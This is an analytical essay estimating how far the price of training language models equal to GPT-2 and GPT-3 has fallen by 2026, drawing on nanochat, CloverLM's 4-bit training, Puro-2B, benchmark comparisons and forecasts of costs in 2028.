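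In 2024 Karpathy released llm.c, a compact program for training models like GPT-2. It reproduced the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, in 45 minutes on eight H100 chips, using 10 billion tokens of text. Other programmers then competed to reach the same result faster, and cut the time to 3 minutes and the text to 0.73 billion tokens. At $3 per GPU-hour, the price of the run fell from $18 to $1.20.

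Karpathy's next project, nanochat, covers every stage of building a small chatbot in about 8,000 lines of code. When it launched in October 2025, Willison reported in *nanochat* (2025) that four hours of training on eight rented H100s, at a cost of about $100, produced a model that could hold a simple conversation. A 12-hour run, which would cost about $290, produced a model slightly better than GPT-2.

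Karpathy judges whether a model has beaten GPT-2 by its CORE score, an average over 22 tests chosen by the developers of a public collection of training text. The tests differ in how well a model can do by guessing, so each result is first put on a common scale:

**scaled score = (accuracy − accuracy from guessing) ÷ (1 − accuracy from guessing)**

On a test with four answer choices per question, 25% correct becomes 0, 62.5% becomes 0.5 and 100% becomes 1. GPT-2's CORE score is 0.2565, so on average it gets about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

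On 29 January 2026 a nanochat model passed that score after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100s, at a cost of $73. By 4 March this took 2.02 hours and cost about $48. Contributors saved most of that hour by replacing the training text with ClimbMix, an Nvidia dataset, which cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

Karpathy's $73 figure covers only the hours of training, not the time spent on testing. He found many of the settings by training smaller models, some in only five minutes. Some choices that worked on small models failed on larger ones, so he also had to check them at full size. Anyone who copies the finished recipe benefits from that work without paying for it.

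A hobbyist can also train a model without renting hardware, although the result is weaker. One developer trained *nanochat d24 base champion*, a 911-million-parameter model, on a single gaming card with 12 gigabytes of memory. Training took about 465 hours, or 19 days, and the model scored 0.151 on CORE, well below GPT-2.

GPT-2 is a much smaller model than GPT-3. Karpathy estimates that a short nanochat run takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and GPT-3 took nearly 8,000 times as much. A training recipe that works in a $48 run might fail at a larger scale, and a test of GPT-2's ability is weak evidence of how much a model knows.

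### CloverLM

The clearest attempt to match GPT-3 on a small budget came in 2026 from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA). Schultheis, Vlassis and colleagues (2026), in *CloverLM*, describe a base model with 4.06 billion parameters, about one forty-third as many as GPT-3. They trained it on 309 billion tokens, almost the same amount of text as OpenAI used. Its training compute was therefore

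6 × 4.06 billion × 309 billion = 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP,

or 2.4% of GPT-3's.

The team used a single server with eight Nvidia B300 chips for about eight days. *Speedrunning GPT3* (2026), a conference abstract on the same project, puts the main run at about 1,600 GPU-hours and $5,600 to $10,000. The lower price is for spot rental, which is cheaper because the provider can take the machine back at short notice, and the higher price is for on-demand rental, which the customer keeps for as long as they pay. These prices work out to $3.50 and $6.25 per GPU-hour. The model's description page gives a wider range of $4,600 to $10,700.

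Both prices are for computing that the public could rent, so they are comparable with the $4.6 million that Li calculated for GPT-3. Like Li's figure, they cover only the final training run.

Training on one server avoids much of the work that made earlier copies of GPT-3 difficult. A run on eight chips has far fewer parts that can fail than one on the 992 that Meta used for OPT-175B, and there is no network between servers to set up. Much of the preparation is also public. IST-DASLab's code repository, *CloverLM*, gives the training command and links to the 610 gigabytes of text, already split into tokens.

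The ISTA team says it invented nothing for the project. It combined a dataset chosen for quality (ClimbMix, which had also sped up nanochat), many small software improvements, and a method for training with 4-bit numbers.

### Training with 4-bit numbers

A computer stores each number in a model as a string of zeros and ones, called bits. Developers have usually trained language models with 16-bit numbers, which can take 65,536 different forms, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. CloverLM uses a 4-bit format called NVFP4, in which a number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these.

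Those few values become useful when the computer multiplies them by a scaling factor. In NVFP4, Nvidia explains, each group of sixteen numbers shares one factor. If the largest number in a group is 0.03, the computer sets the factor to 0.005, so that 6 stands for 0.03. The group can then hold 0, 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01, 0.015, 0.02 and 0.03. The computer rounds a value of 0.012 to 0.01, which is a tolerable error.

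One unusually large number can reduce the precision of the rest of its group. If the largest were 0.3 instead of 0.03, the factor would be 0.05 and the smallest value above zero would be 0.025, so the 0.012 would round to 0. Small groups limit this loss because an outlier affects only the fifteen other numbers in its group.

Training is more sensitive to rounding than running a finished model, because each step changes the parameters by a tiny amount. If rounding pushes those changes in one direction, the errors build up over hundreds of thousands of steps. The ISTA team used Quartet II, a method its members had helped develop, to keep rounding from biasing these changes. They ran the large multiplications inside the model's layers in 4 bits and kept some sensitive parts, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers, in 16 bits.

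Low precision saves money because a chip can do more small multiplications at once and has less data to move. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists one Nvidia workstation card's peak speed as 504 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 2,015 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Real training runs speed up by much less than four times, since only some of the work uses 4-bit numbers and converting to them takes time. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes another model of about CloverLM's size, reports that a different 4-bit method made training only about 20% faster overall.

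If CloverLM gained no more than that, a 16-bit version would have cost about $6,700 to $12,000. The true gain may have been larger. CloverLM's chips averaged about 1,300 trillion useful operations per second, which is 58% of the B300's peak 16-bit speed. The Beam project reached 21% of that peak on the same type of chip, though its run differed in other ways. Even so, the number format accounts for a small part of the difference between $10,000 and $4.6 million.

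### How close CloverLM comes to GPT-3

The ISTA team compared CloverLM with published scores for GPT-3 and Meta's copy of it, OPT-175B. The prompts contained no examples except on MMLU, the 57-subject exam.

| Test | CloverLM | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, challenge (school science), relative scoring | 50.9 | 51.4 | – |
| ARC, easy, relative scoring | 72.4 | 68.8 | – |
| ARC, challenge, plain scoring | 46.3 | – | 41.2 |
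| ARC, easy, plain scoring | 80.0 | – | 75.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 71.7 | 78.9 | 78.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 80.6 | 81.0 | 81.2 |
| **Average of the four tests, relative scoring for ARC** | 68.9 | 70.0 | – |
| **Average of the four tests, plain scoring for ARC** | 69.6 | – | 69.0 |
| MMLU, with examples | 41.9 | 43.9 | 31.8 |
| LAMBADA (giving the last word of a passage) | 61.1 | 76.2 | – |
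| Natural Questions (facts) | 7.8 | 14.6 | – |

On the four multiple-choice tests, CloverLM's average is level with OPT-175B's and about one point below GPT-3's. The tests have a limited number of questions, so a different selection could easily move CloverLM's average by half a point or more. GPT-3's score is similarly uncertain, so it is fair to call CloverLM and GPT-3 roughly equal on this average.

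However, the gaps on individual tests are much larger than the gap between the averages. CloverLM is 3.6 points ahead of GPT-3 on the easy science questions and 7.2 points behind on HellaSwag. A different choice of four tests could have put it clearly ahead or clearly behind.

The scoring method also matters. In plain scoring, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability, which favours options that are common phrases whatever the question. Relative scoring, which OpenAI used for GPT-3 on ARC, corrects for this by comparing each option's probability with and without the question. Switching from plain to relative scoring raises CloverLM's score by 4.6 points on the harder science questions and lowers it by 7.6 on the easier ones. Both changes are larger than its average distance from GPT-3, so a comparison is of little use unless both models were scored the same way.

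CloverLM does worst on tasks that require producing an answer instead of choosing one. It scores 15 points below GPT-3 on LAMBADA and answers about half as many questions correctly on Natural Questions. Schultheis and colleagues attribute this to its size, which fits OpenAI's earlier suggestion that larger models hold more facts.

CloverLM also has a context window of only 1,024 tokens, half the length of GPT-3's, so fewer examples fit in a prompt. Examples raised GPT-3's LAMBADA score by ten points. CloverLM was given examples on only one test in the table, MMLU, where they raised its score from 39.4% to 41.9%.

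These results don't show that CloverLM is an equal-loss model, one that predicts text as well as GPT-3. The corrected version of DeepMind's formula gives a loss of 2.17 for a model with CloverLM's parameter and token counts, and 2.01 for GPT-3. Better training text and methods have probably closed some of that gap since 2022, as they did for LLaMA-13B. But CloverLM is well behind GPT-3 on LAMBADA, which is the test in the table closest to a measure of loss because it tests word prediction, the task the models were trained on.

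The title of the project's abstract describes the model as "(Almost-) GPT3-175B-Quality", while the title in the citation on the model's page refers to OPT-175B's quality. The comparison with OPT-175B has better support, at least for multiple-choice questions. A person with $10,000 can train a model that is about as good as GPT-3 at picking answers to school science questions, but clearly worse at recalling facts.

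### Puro-2B

Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing used gaming cards and far more text to train Puro-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters that they described in August 2026. They trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 700 per parameter, which is 35 times the ratio that gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute. Training took 1.68 × 10²² FLOP, about twice as much as CloverLM and a nineteenth as much as GPT-3.

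The training ran in two phases on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. The first phase used 24 cards for ten days and the second used 96 cards for a week. In the second phase, the group increased the share of mathematics and code and put the better material later. They then averaged the parameters of six copies of the model saved near the end. Most of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers. In a test on a slightly smaller model, this made training 1.36 times as fast as with 16-bit numbers, with a very small loss in quality.

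The whole run took 22,514 GPU-hours, which Luo and colleagues price at $6,900. A shorter version, with half as much text in the second phase, took 14,262 GPU-hours and cost $4,400.

Luo and colleagues compared Puro-2B with other small models, not with GPT-3. Puro-2B averaged 57.8 across 15 tests, between two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B (55.1) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (60.7).

The $6,900 Puro-2B did better than GPT-3 on the exam questions in MMLU but worse on HellaSwag, which tests following an everyday story. With examples in the prompt, it scored 57.4% on MMLU against GPT-3's 43.9%, and 63.2% on HellaSwag against GPT-3's 79.3%. It also scored lower on WinoGrande, the pronoun test, with 60.6% against the 70.2% GPT-3 got without any examples. The two groups ran their tests differently, so small gaps would mean nothing, but these are large.

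### Repricing Puro-2B

A member of the public cannot expect to pay as little as $6,900. That figure assumes 31 cents per GPU-hour, which Luo and colleagues calculated by spreading the cost of their hardware and electricity over five years. At that rate, a server with eight cards costs about $1,763 a month. They say that some private providers quoted them similar prices, but that Nvidia's licence terms prevent the card from being widely available for public rental.

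Ninety-six cards at that rate cost about $1.27 million over five years, and the run used them for a week. The group did not pay for all of this itself, because Yanfu Investments, an investment company, provided computing. One person could do the same work in about four months on a single eight-card server if it ran as efficiently, but would first have to buy the server.

Luo and colleagues also list public rental prices for other chips, which allow a fairer estimate. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card of the same generation as the RTX 5090, has 2.4 times the peak speed and rents for $1.89 an hour. If the run used the same share of the card's peak speed, it would take about 9,400 GPU-hours and cost $17,700. On H100s at $3.25 an hour, using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilization, it would take 11,800 GPU-hours and cost about $38,000.

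| Basis | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, owned, as Luo and colleagues report | 22,514 | $6,900 |
| RTX PRO 6000, rented at $1.89 | 9,400 | $17,700 |
| H100, rented at $3.25, 70% utilization | 6,700 | $21,900 |
| H100, rented at $3.25, 40% utilization | 11,800 | $38,000 |

The third row matters for the group's claim that Puro-2B is much cheaper than its rivals. For most rival models whose developers did not publish GPU-hours, Luo and colleagues assumed rented H100s at 70% utilization, which is very high. That gives $84,000 for Qwen2-1.5B, 12 times the figure for Puro-2B. But this compares a rental price for Qwen2-1.5B with an ownership cost for Puro-2B. Priced the same way, Puro-2B costs $21,900, and Qwen2-1.5B costs just under four times as much. The remaining saving comes from Puro-2B needing less compute.

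At public prices, Puro-2B costs two to four times as much to train as CloverLM, even at CloverLM's on-demand rate. The difference comes mostly from how much arithmetic each model took and whether the chips ran it in 4-bit, 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

Luo and colleagues are unusually clear about what else their figure omits:

- collecting, cleaning and arranging the training text
- the test runs they used to choose that text
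- experiments on the model's design, and failed runs
- testing the finished model and teaching it to follow instructions
- ordinary processors, storage and networking
- the researchers' time

Some of these were substantial. The group reran the second phase with the same text in random order to test whether the order mattered. That phase accounts for about $5,050 of the $6,900, so the first phase and both versions of the second cost about $12,000 at the group's own rate. The group also compared three ways of finishing the run and released the model that scored best.

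### Help from larger models

Cheap training runs depend on text that much larger language models have written, rewritten or selected. GPT-3 was trained mainly on filtered web pages, but by 2026 a small team could download this kind of text.

ClimbMix, which the ISTA team used, draws on two public collections, Nvidia's Nemotron-CC and Hugging Face's SmolLM-Corpus. For Nemotron-CC, Nvidia used language models to rephrase web pages and turn some of them into questions and answers. SmolLM-Corpus includes textbooks and stories written by Mistral's Mixtral model, and web pages selected by a program trained on ratings from Meta's Llama 3. Puro-2B's training text also includes synthetic material, and the group added 12.7 billion tokens of instructions and answers in the second phase.

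A small model can learn more per token from text of this kind than from ordinary web pages, because the text is well organised, explains things directly, and much of it resembles the tests. Neither team's bill includes the cost of producing this text, because Nvidia and Hugging Face paid for it and released the text for free. A person with eight B300 chips and only the text available in 2020 would almost certainly have trained a worse model than CloverLM.

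Luo and colleagues also relied on a larger training run to choose their text. For each candidate dataset, they trained Qwen3-0.6B, an existing Alibaba model with 600 million parameters, on a sample for 2,000 steps and then gave it the same 15 tests they later used for Puro-2B. Alibaba had trained Qwen3-0.6B on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly eight times Puro-2B's training compute. Without a capable model to start from, Luo and colleagues would have learned much less from short test runs about which text was useful.

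Choosing training text by its effect on test scores can make those scores misleading. The mildest problem, which can arise without any cheating, is that the chosen text suits the tests, so the model improves more on them than elsewhere. For example, a mixture rich in school science will teach a model more science and raise its ARC score, but may not make it any better at continuing a novel.

Contamination is a worse problem. It happens when test questions or close copies of them appear in the training text, so the model can remember answers instead of working them out. Schultheis and colleagues warn that ClimbMix's makers adjusted its mixture according to test scores and that nobody had checked the underlying collections for test questions, and they advise caution about CloverLM's strong results. GPT-3 also has this problem, because OpenAI discovered the faulty filter too late to fix it.

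Luo and colleagues say that many of their datasets had been through some checks, but that they did not search the whole collection for overlaps with their tests. They acknowledge that such contamination could explain part of the benefit they found from placing better text later. As an indirect check, they gave both versions of the model the same further training on mathematics problems, excluding any that overlapped with the tests. The version trained on ordered text still scored about two percentage points higher. This makes it less likely that contamination explains the whole benefit, but doesn't show how much it inflated the original scores.

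CloverLM's scores fit either explanation. It does best on multiple-choice science questions. Training on a dataset full of educational text could help with these, but they also appear in many forms on the web. It does worst on LAMBADA, which uses passages from novels, and on questions about particular facts. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by giving CloverLM and an older model questions written after both were trained. GPT-3 may be hard to include because OpenAI never released its parameters, but OPT-175B and BLOOM could take its place.

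### What a full-size copy would cost in 2026

CloverLM and Puro-2B are both far smaller than GPT-3. Training a full-size copy would still take 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, almost 42 times CloverLM's compute. At CloverLM's training efficiency, that would require about 67,000 GPU-hours on B300s and cost roughly $235,000 at spot prices or $420,000 on demand.

Those figures assume that 4-bit training works as well and as efficiently for a model 43 times larger. They also assume that the copy can use its chips as fully as CloverLM did. This is uncertain because the copy would need several servers with fast connections between them, and chips lose time waiting for data from one another. Training normally needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the parameters, their corrections and a record of earlier corrections. For 175 billion parameters that is 2.8 terabytes, and a server with eight B300s has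 about 2.3. With 64 chips the run would take at least six weeks.

A more cautious estimate uses ordinary 16-bit training on H100s. At 40% utilization, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the copy would take 220,000 GPU-hours, or $660,000 at $3 an hour.

Other evidence suggests that even this may be optimistic. The copy would cost about $1.15 million at CloverLM's on-demand rate and the 21% utilization that the Beam project got from its B300s. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the American AI company Magic, puts the cost of about half of GPT-3's training compute at roughly $0.5 million on Nvidia's GB200 chips, which implies about $1 million for the full amount.

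| Basis for the estimate | GPU-hours | Price of a full-size copy |
|---|---|---|
| CloverLM's cost per operation, spot | 67,000 (B300) | $235,000 |
| CloverLM's cost per operation, on demand | 67,000 (B300) | $420,000 |
| H100s at 40% utilization and $3 an hour | 220,000 (H100) | $660,000 |
| Magic's price for half the compute, doubled | – | about $1 million |
| B300s at Beam's utilization, on demand | 185,000 (B300) | $1.15 million |

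At Puro-2B's cost per operation, training a GPT-3-scale model would cost only $129,000. That estimate is not usable because it relies on the 31-cent hourly rate for an RTX 5090, which has just 32 gigabytes of memory and a slow connection to other cards. Luo and colleagues expect the limited memory to hinder work on larger models.

The final run for a full-size copy in 2026 therefore costs roughly $250,000 to a little over $1 million. That is well below Li's $4.6 million, though the upper end is not much less than the $1.2 million that BLOOM's run cost in 2022. A budget of $10,000 buys only 1% to 4% of the arithmetic.

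Magic's staff say that a model they trained with half of GPT-3's compute matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model of 2026.

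## Where the savings came from and how fast the price is falling

Li priced GPT-3's training run at $4.6 million in June 2020. Six years later, according to *Speedrunning GPT3*, CloverLM's main run cost between $5,600 and $10,000. The price had fallen by a factor of 460 to 820. CloverLM needed much less arithmetic than GPT-3, and each dollar bought much more arithmetic.

### Less compute, and more compute per dollar

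| | GPT-3, as Li priced it | CloverLM |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.14 × 10²³ | 7.5 × 10²¹ |
| Price of the final run | $4.6 million | $5,600 to $10,000 |
| FLOP per dollar | 6.8 × 10¹⁶ | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ to 1.35 × 10¹⁸ |

CloverLM used 42 times less compute than GPT-3 (first row), and a dollar bought 11 times more compute at the on-demand price and 20 times more at the spot price (last row). Apart from rounding, multiplying the compute saving by each of these gives the 460-fold and 820-fold falls in price. Over six years, the price fell by an average factor of 2.8 to 3.1 a year. Each year, the compute needed fell 1.9-fold and the compute a dollar bought grew 1.5-fold to 1.6-fold.

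An hour of chip rental did not get cheaper, but it now buys much more computation. Li assumed $1.50 an hour for a V100, while CloverLM's prices work out to $3.50 to $6.25 an hour for a B300. Li expected 28 trillion operations per second from each V100, and CloverLM's chips averaged about 1,300 trillion, 47 times as many. Most of that increase comes from a 20-fold rise in the peak speed for 16-bit numbers. The remaining factor of 2.3 comes from 4-bit numbers and software that keeps the chips busier.

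The result applies only to an equal-score model on the four multiple-choice tests where CloverLM's average is close to GPT-3's. A buyer who wanted something closer to GPT-3 would have seen a smaller fall:

- **A full-size copy** costs about $235,000 to $1.15 million in 2026. That is 4 to 20 times less than Li's figure, or a fall of 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold a year.
- **A model with LLaMA-13B's compute** would cost about $58,000 to $104,000 at CloverLM's cost per operation. LLaMA-13B slightly beat GPT-3 on Natural Questions, where CloverLM got half GPT-3's score. On this standard the price fell 44-fold to 79-fold, or about twofold a year.

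### What made up the 42-fold saving in compute

Part of the saving came from a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. According to the corrected version of DeepMind's formula, OpenAI could have reached GPT-3's predicted loss with 1.6 times less compute by using the best balance. This doesn't account for the remaining factor of about 26.

Better training text, better training methods and an easier target all contributed to the 26. CloverLM does not match GPT-3 at predicting the last word of a passage or at recalling facts, so some of the apparent saving comes from meeting a lower standard. No experiment separates these three causes for CloverLM. The best available evidence comes from ablations on other small models, which compare training with and without a single change.

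**Training text.** The clearest result comes from nanochat, where switching to the ClimbMix dataset cut the time to reach GPT-2's CORE score of 0.2565 from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a 1.37-fold saving. A little of that saving came from stopping closer to the target. The software company Apidog lists the earlier record as a 26-layer model that scored 0.2602 and the ClimbMix record as a 24-layer model that scored 0.2571. CloverLM's developers also used ClimbMix, but nobody has measured how much it saved them.

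An optimizer is the rule for turning calculated errors into changes to the model's parameters. Adam, the usual choice, sets the size of the change for each parameter separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, works out the change for a whole table of parameters at once. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* credits Muon with part of nanochat's savings but does not say how much. CloverLM's developers used Adam, so none of its savings came from Muon.

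Luo and colleagues trained Puro-2B with MuonH, a variant of Muon that keeps the overall size of each table fixed. They compared the two at five model sizes, from 170 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and estimated that ordinary Muon needed 1.19 times as much compute to reach the same loss. They had searched for Muon's best settings only at the two smallest sizes and estimated them for the other three, which may have favoured MuonH. In a separate test at 170 million parameters, ordinary Muon almost matched MuonH once they gave it the same schedule of step sizes, so most of the gain may come from the schedule. Neither test shows how much compute Muon saves compared with Adam.

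**Lower precision.** Luo and colleagues also trained the five models with both 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The 8-bit models had a slightly higher loss at every size and would have needed about 2% more compute to make up the difference. Since 8-bit training ran 1.36 times as fast on the largest model, the net gain was 1.34-fold.

Nvidia advertises 4-bit training as about twice as fast as 16-bit training, but Dory1.0-4B's developers sped up training by only about 20% with their own 4-bit method. CloverLM's result is compatible with either figure. A 16-bit run would have reached 29% of the chips' peak if 4-bit numbers doubled CloverLM's speed, or 48% if they increased it by 20%. Other developers have reported utilization at both levels.

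The quality of 4-bit training seems to hold up in larger runs. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Agrusa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained on 10 trillion tokens using 4-bit numbers. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, compared with 62.62% for a version trained with 8-bit numbers. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the 4-bit run took more than twice GPT-3's compute. Nvidia has an interest in the result because it sells the chips that support this format, but CloverLM's developers had no trouble with it either.

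Luo and colleagues calculate that their gaming cards give 2.7 times as much peak speed per dollar as Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip. This figure depends on their estimate that the cards, which they own, cost 31 cents an hour. At the prices they list, the closest card that the public can rent, the RTX PRO 6000, gives only 1.08 times as much as the H200, so the choice of chip saves a renter almost nothing.

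### Puro-2B's relation between cost and score

Luo and colleagues report that, among the changes to the training method, ordering the training text and averaging several saved copies of the model together gave the largest saving, 2.4-fold. They measured this gain in test scores and then converted it into dollars.

For the conversion, they trained five versions of the model with the text in random order. All five started from the same first phase, which cost $1,840, and then trained on between 60 billion and 960 billion more tokens. Luo and colleagues fitted this formula to the average scores on 15 tests:

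**score = a + b × log₂(total cost − cost of the first phase)**

The logarithm means that each doubling of second-phase spending adds the same number of points, b. The reported dollar figures imply that b is about 1. Raising the $6,900 run's score by one point would cost another $5,050 in the second phase, and the next point would cost another $10,100.

The final Puro-2B scored 57.81, while the version trained on the same amount of text in random order scored 55.99. According to the formula, random order would need a total of $16,550 to reach 57.81, which is 2.4 times what the run cost. Ordering the text without the averaging scored 57.17, equivalent to $11,360, or a 1.65-fold saving. (One passage of the technical report gives these gains as 3.40 and 2.65, but its own dollar figures support the lower numbers.)

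The estimated saving is sensitive to small errors in the score, because gaining one point requires doubling the spending. An error of half a point either way in the final score could put the saving anywhere from 1.8-fold to 3.3-fold. The $16,550 is also an extrapolation, since the most expensive random-order run cost $6,900. The two longest of those runs differ by only 0.45 points, where the formula predicts a full point. That could be chance, or it could mean that a 2-billion-parameter model gains less and less from extra text.

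The formula can help someone decide how much to spend on this recipe. Luo and colleagues don't offer it as a rule for larger models or other training text, and it doesn't predict how prices will change.

### Why the gains cannot be multiplied

| Change to Puro-2B's training | Compared with | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards | H200 chips | 2.7-fold |
| 8-bit numbers | 16-bit numbers | 1.34-fold |
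| MuonH | Muon | 1.19-fold |
| Ordered text and averaging | Random order | 2.4-fold |

Multiplying these four gains gives a saving of more than tenfold. Luo and colleagues warn that this figure is only illustrative, because no experiment compared a run with all four changes to a run with none.

The gains are measured in different units. The figure for the cards is peak speed per dollar, the figures for 8-bit numbers and MuonH come from the loss of small models, and the figure for ordered text comes from test scores. A change that lowers the loss may improve test scores by less. The small models also trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while Puro-2B trained on 700. A better optimizer might save less in such a long run.

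Changes can also interact. Two improvements that each halve the compute by removing the same waste still save only half when combined, not three-quarters. Some changes help only when combined with others. Averaging saved copies of Puro-2B lowered the score by 0.42 points when the text was in random order and raised it by 0.01 when the text was ordered. It helped only after the group also stopped reducing the learning rate near the end of training.

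The likely reason is that developers normally make the corrections very small by the end of a run, so the best text, which comes last, has little effect on the model. Keeping the corrections larger lets the model learn more from that text but makes the parameters jump around, and averaging smooths out the jumps. With all three changes, the score was 0.69 points higher than with the ordering and larger corrections alone. But the result depended on where the group restarted training. An earlier restart gave 56.80, worse than ordering the text alone. The group kept the better of the two results, so the 2.4-fold gain is probably somewhat larger than another team should expect.

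### Other estimates of the yearly rate

Published estimates of how fast training gets cheaper range from about twofold to fourfold a year. Some measure dollars and others measure only compute, and they use different standards of performance.

| Estimate | Fixed level of performance | What falls | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to CloverLM, 2020–2026 | Four multiple-choice tests | Price | 2.8 to 3.1-fold |
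| The same | The same | Compute | 1.9-fold |
| Karpathy, 2019–2026 | GPT-2's average on 22 tests | Price | 2.5-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2012–2023 | Prediction of standard texts | Compute | 2.8-fold |
| An analyst's estimate, 2020–2024 | GPT-3's general ability | Compute | 3.6-fold |

Karpathy's figure of 2.5-fold a year, which Willison (2026) quotes, is based on the price of matching GPT-2's performance, which fell from $43,000 to $73, roughly 600-fold, in seven years. The figure reflects cheaper computing as well as better methods, so it should be compared with the 2.8-fold to 3.1-fold fall in price, not the estimates for compute. The two are close, although GPT-2's performance is much easier to match. Karpathy thinks 2.5 is too low because the training recipe can still improve. By March 2026 the price was $48, which raises the rate to about 2.6-fold a year.

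The estimate of 3.6-fold a year is the least reliable. In early 2024, an analyst who was not a machine-learning specialist estimated how much less compute OpenAI would need to match GPT-3 than it had used four years earlier. The analyst guessed a range for the savings from each of several improvements, including better model design, mixture-of-experts models, better training text and a better balance of parameters and tokens. Multiplying random draws from those ranges gave a median of 170 times less compute, or about 3.6-fold a year.

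Interacting gains are a problem for this method, which the analyst acknowledged and tried to allow for. The analyst also assumed that better balance gave about a threefold saving, following MosaicML's calculation, but the corrected formula gives 1.6-fold. This change alone would cut the estimate from 170 to about 90. The estimate also includes secret improvements OpenAI might have made, which would not help anyone outside the company. CloverLM's developers actually trained their model, and with two more years of published research they used 42 times less compute than GPT-3.

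Epoch AI's estimate has better evidence. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared the losses of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a fall known as algorithmic progress. At that rate, matching GPT-3 in 2026 should have taken about 500 times less compute, rather than CloverLM's 42 times less. But their range for the halving time is wide, from about 5 to 14 months. Halving every 14 months gives a 35-fold reduction over six years, so CloverLM's result is near the slow end of their range.

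*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation. It argues that some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The researchers began with an estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their small-scale ablations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other improvements in the research literature for less than another tenfold. They traced most of the rest to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which GPT-3 and nearly all later language models use. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as they used more compute.

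The balance between parameters and text is a simple example of how this happens. At GPT-3's scale, correcting the balance reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.6. A developer who followed Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 advice up to about 100 times GPT-3's compute would have trained a model with 5.3 trillion parameters on 970 billion tokens. By the corrected formula, a model with the right balance would reach the same loss with 5.3 times less compute. The same correction therefore saves a leading company much more than it saves a hobbyist.

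If Gundlach and colleagues are right, Epoch AI's rate overstates how fast compute needs are falling for people with small budgets. The switch to the transformer also came before GPT-3, so it cannot have contributed to the fall since 2020. For a small equal-score model, CloverLM's rate of 1.9-fold a year is a better guide to the fall in compute, though it is a single example with a narrow target.

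### Rental prices in 2025 and 2026

The price of renting an H100 barely changed between late 2025 and the summer of 2026. In October 2025, Willison (2025) reported that Karpathy suggested renting a server with eight H100s for around $24 an hour, or $3 per chip. Karpathy used the same price in early 2026, and Luo and colleagues used $3.25 that summer. The 8% difference is too small to show that prices rose, since rental companies charge different amounts for the same chip. But these quotes show no sign of the steep fall assumed by a forecast based on the past six years.

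Older chips did get cheaper. MosaicML charged $2 to $2.50 an hour in 2023 for an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, and Luo and colleagues list the same chip at $1.29 in 2026, roughly a third to a half less.

Newer chips also offer less extra value than their speed suggests, because they cost more to rent. The table uses the rental prices Luo and colleagues list and assumes each chip runs at its full advertised speed.

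| Chip | Price per hour | FLOP per dollar, 16-bit | FLOP per dollar, lowest precision listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 80 gigabytes | $1.79 | 0.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.6 × 10¹⁸ (16-bit) |
| H200 | $4.00 | 0.9 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ (8-bit) |
| RTX PRO 6000 | $1.89 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ (4-bit) |

With 16-bit numbers, the newest of these chips gives only about one and a half times as much compute per dollar as Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, but with 4-bit numbers it gives six times as much. Much of the recent gain for renters has therefore depended on training with fewer bits per number. Chip makers cannot halve the number of bits many more times, because a 2-bit number can take only four values.

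### The price in 2028

Training a model with the same score will probably cost between $300 and $5,000 in mid-2028. This estimate starts from CloverLM's cost of $5,600 to $10,000 and applies three different rates of price decline over two years.

| Case | Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly rise in compute per dollar | Price in mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.37-fold | None | $3,000 to $5,300 |
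| Past trend continues | 1.9-fold | 1.5 to 1.6-fold | $600 to $1,300 |
| Fast | 2.8-fold | 1.6-fold | $280 to $500 |

The slow case assumes one improvement a year as large as the gain from nanochat's change of dataset, and no fall in the rental price per operation. The fast case combines Epoch AI's rate of algorithmic progress with the growth in compute per dollar since 2020.

The middle case may be too optimistic about hardware, given the flat H100 prices and the limit on smaller number formats. But AI systems have begun to improve training methods. Apidog reports that changes found by an AI agent helped cut nanochat's record from 2.02 hours to 1.80 and then 1.65, which would bring the price to about $40. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, treats nanochat's speed-ups as evidence of how far AI agents can accelerate AI research. A 1.2-fold gain on a very small model doesn't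 show that agents will find similar gains for a model of CloverLM's size, but it makes the slow case less likely.

All three cases assume that:

- the target is still GPT-3's average on the same four multiple-choice tests
- the person rents the chips and pays only for the final run
- someone else has already published a working recipe and the training text
- the text does not contain more of the test questions than it did in 2026

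If the last assumption fails, the price could fall further without the models getting any better. A person who also wanted GPT-3's factual knowledge would pay more than the table shows. The price of a full-size copy depends only on compute per dollar. If compute per dollar grows 1.6-fold a year, a copy will cost about $90,000 to $450,000 in 2028. If rental prices stay flat, it will cost the same as in 2026.

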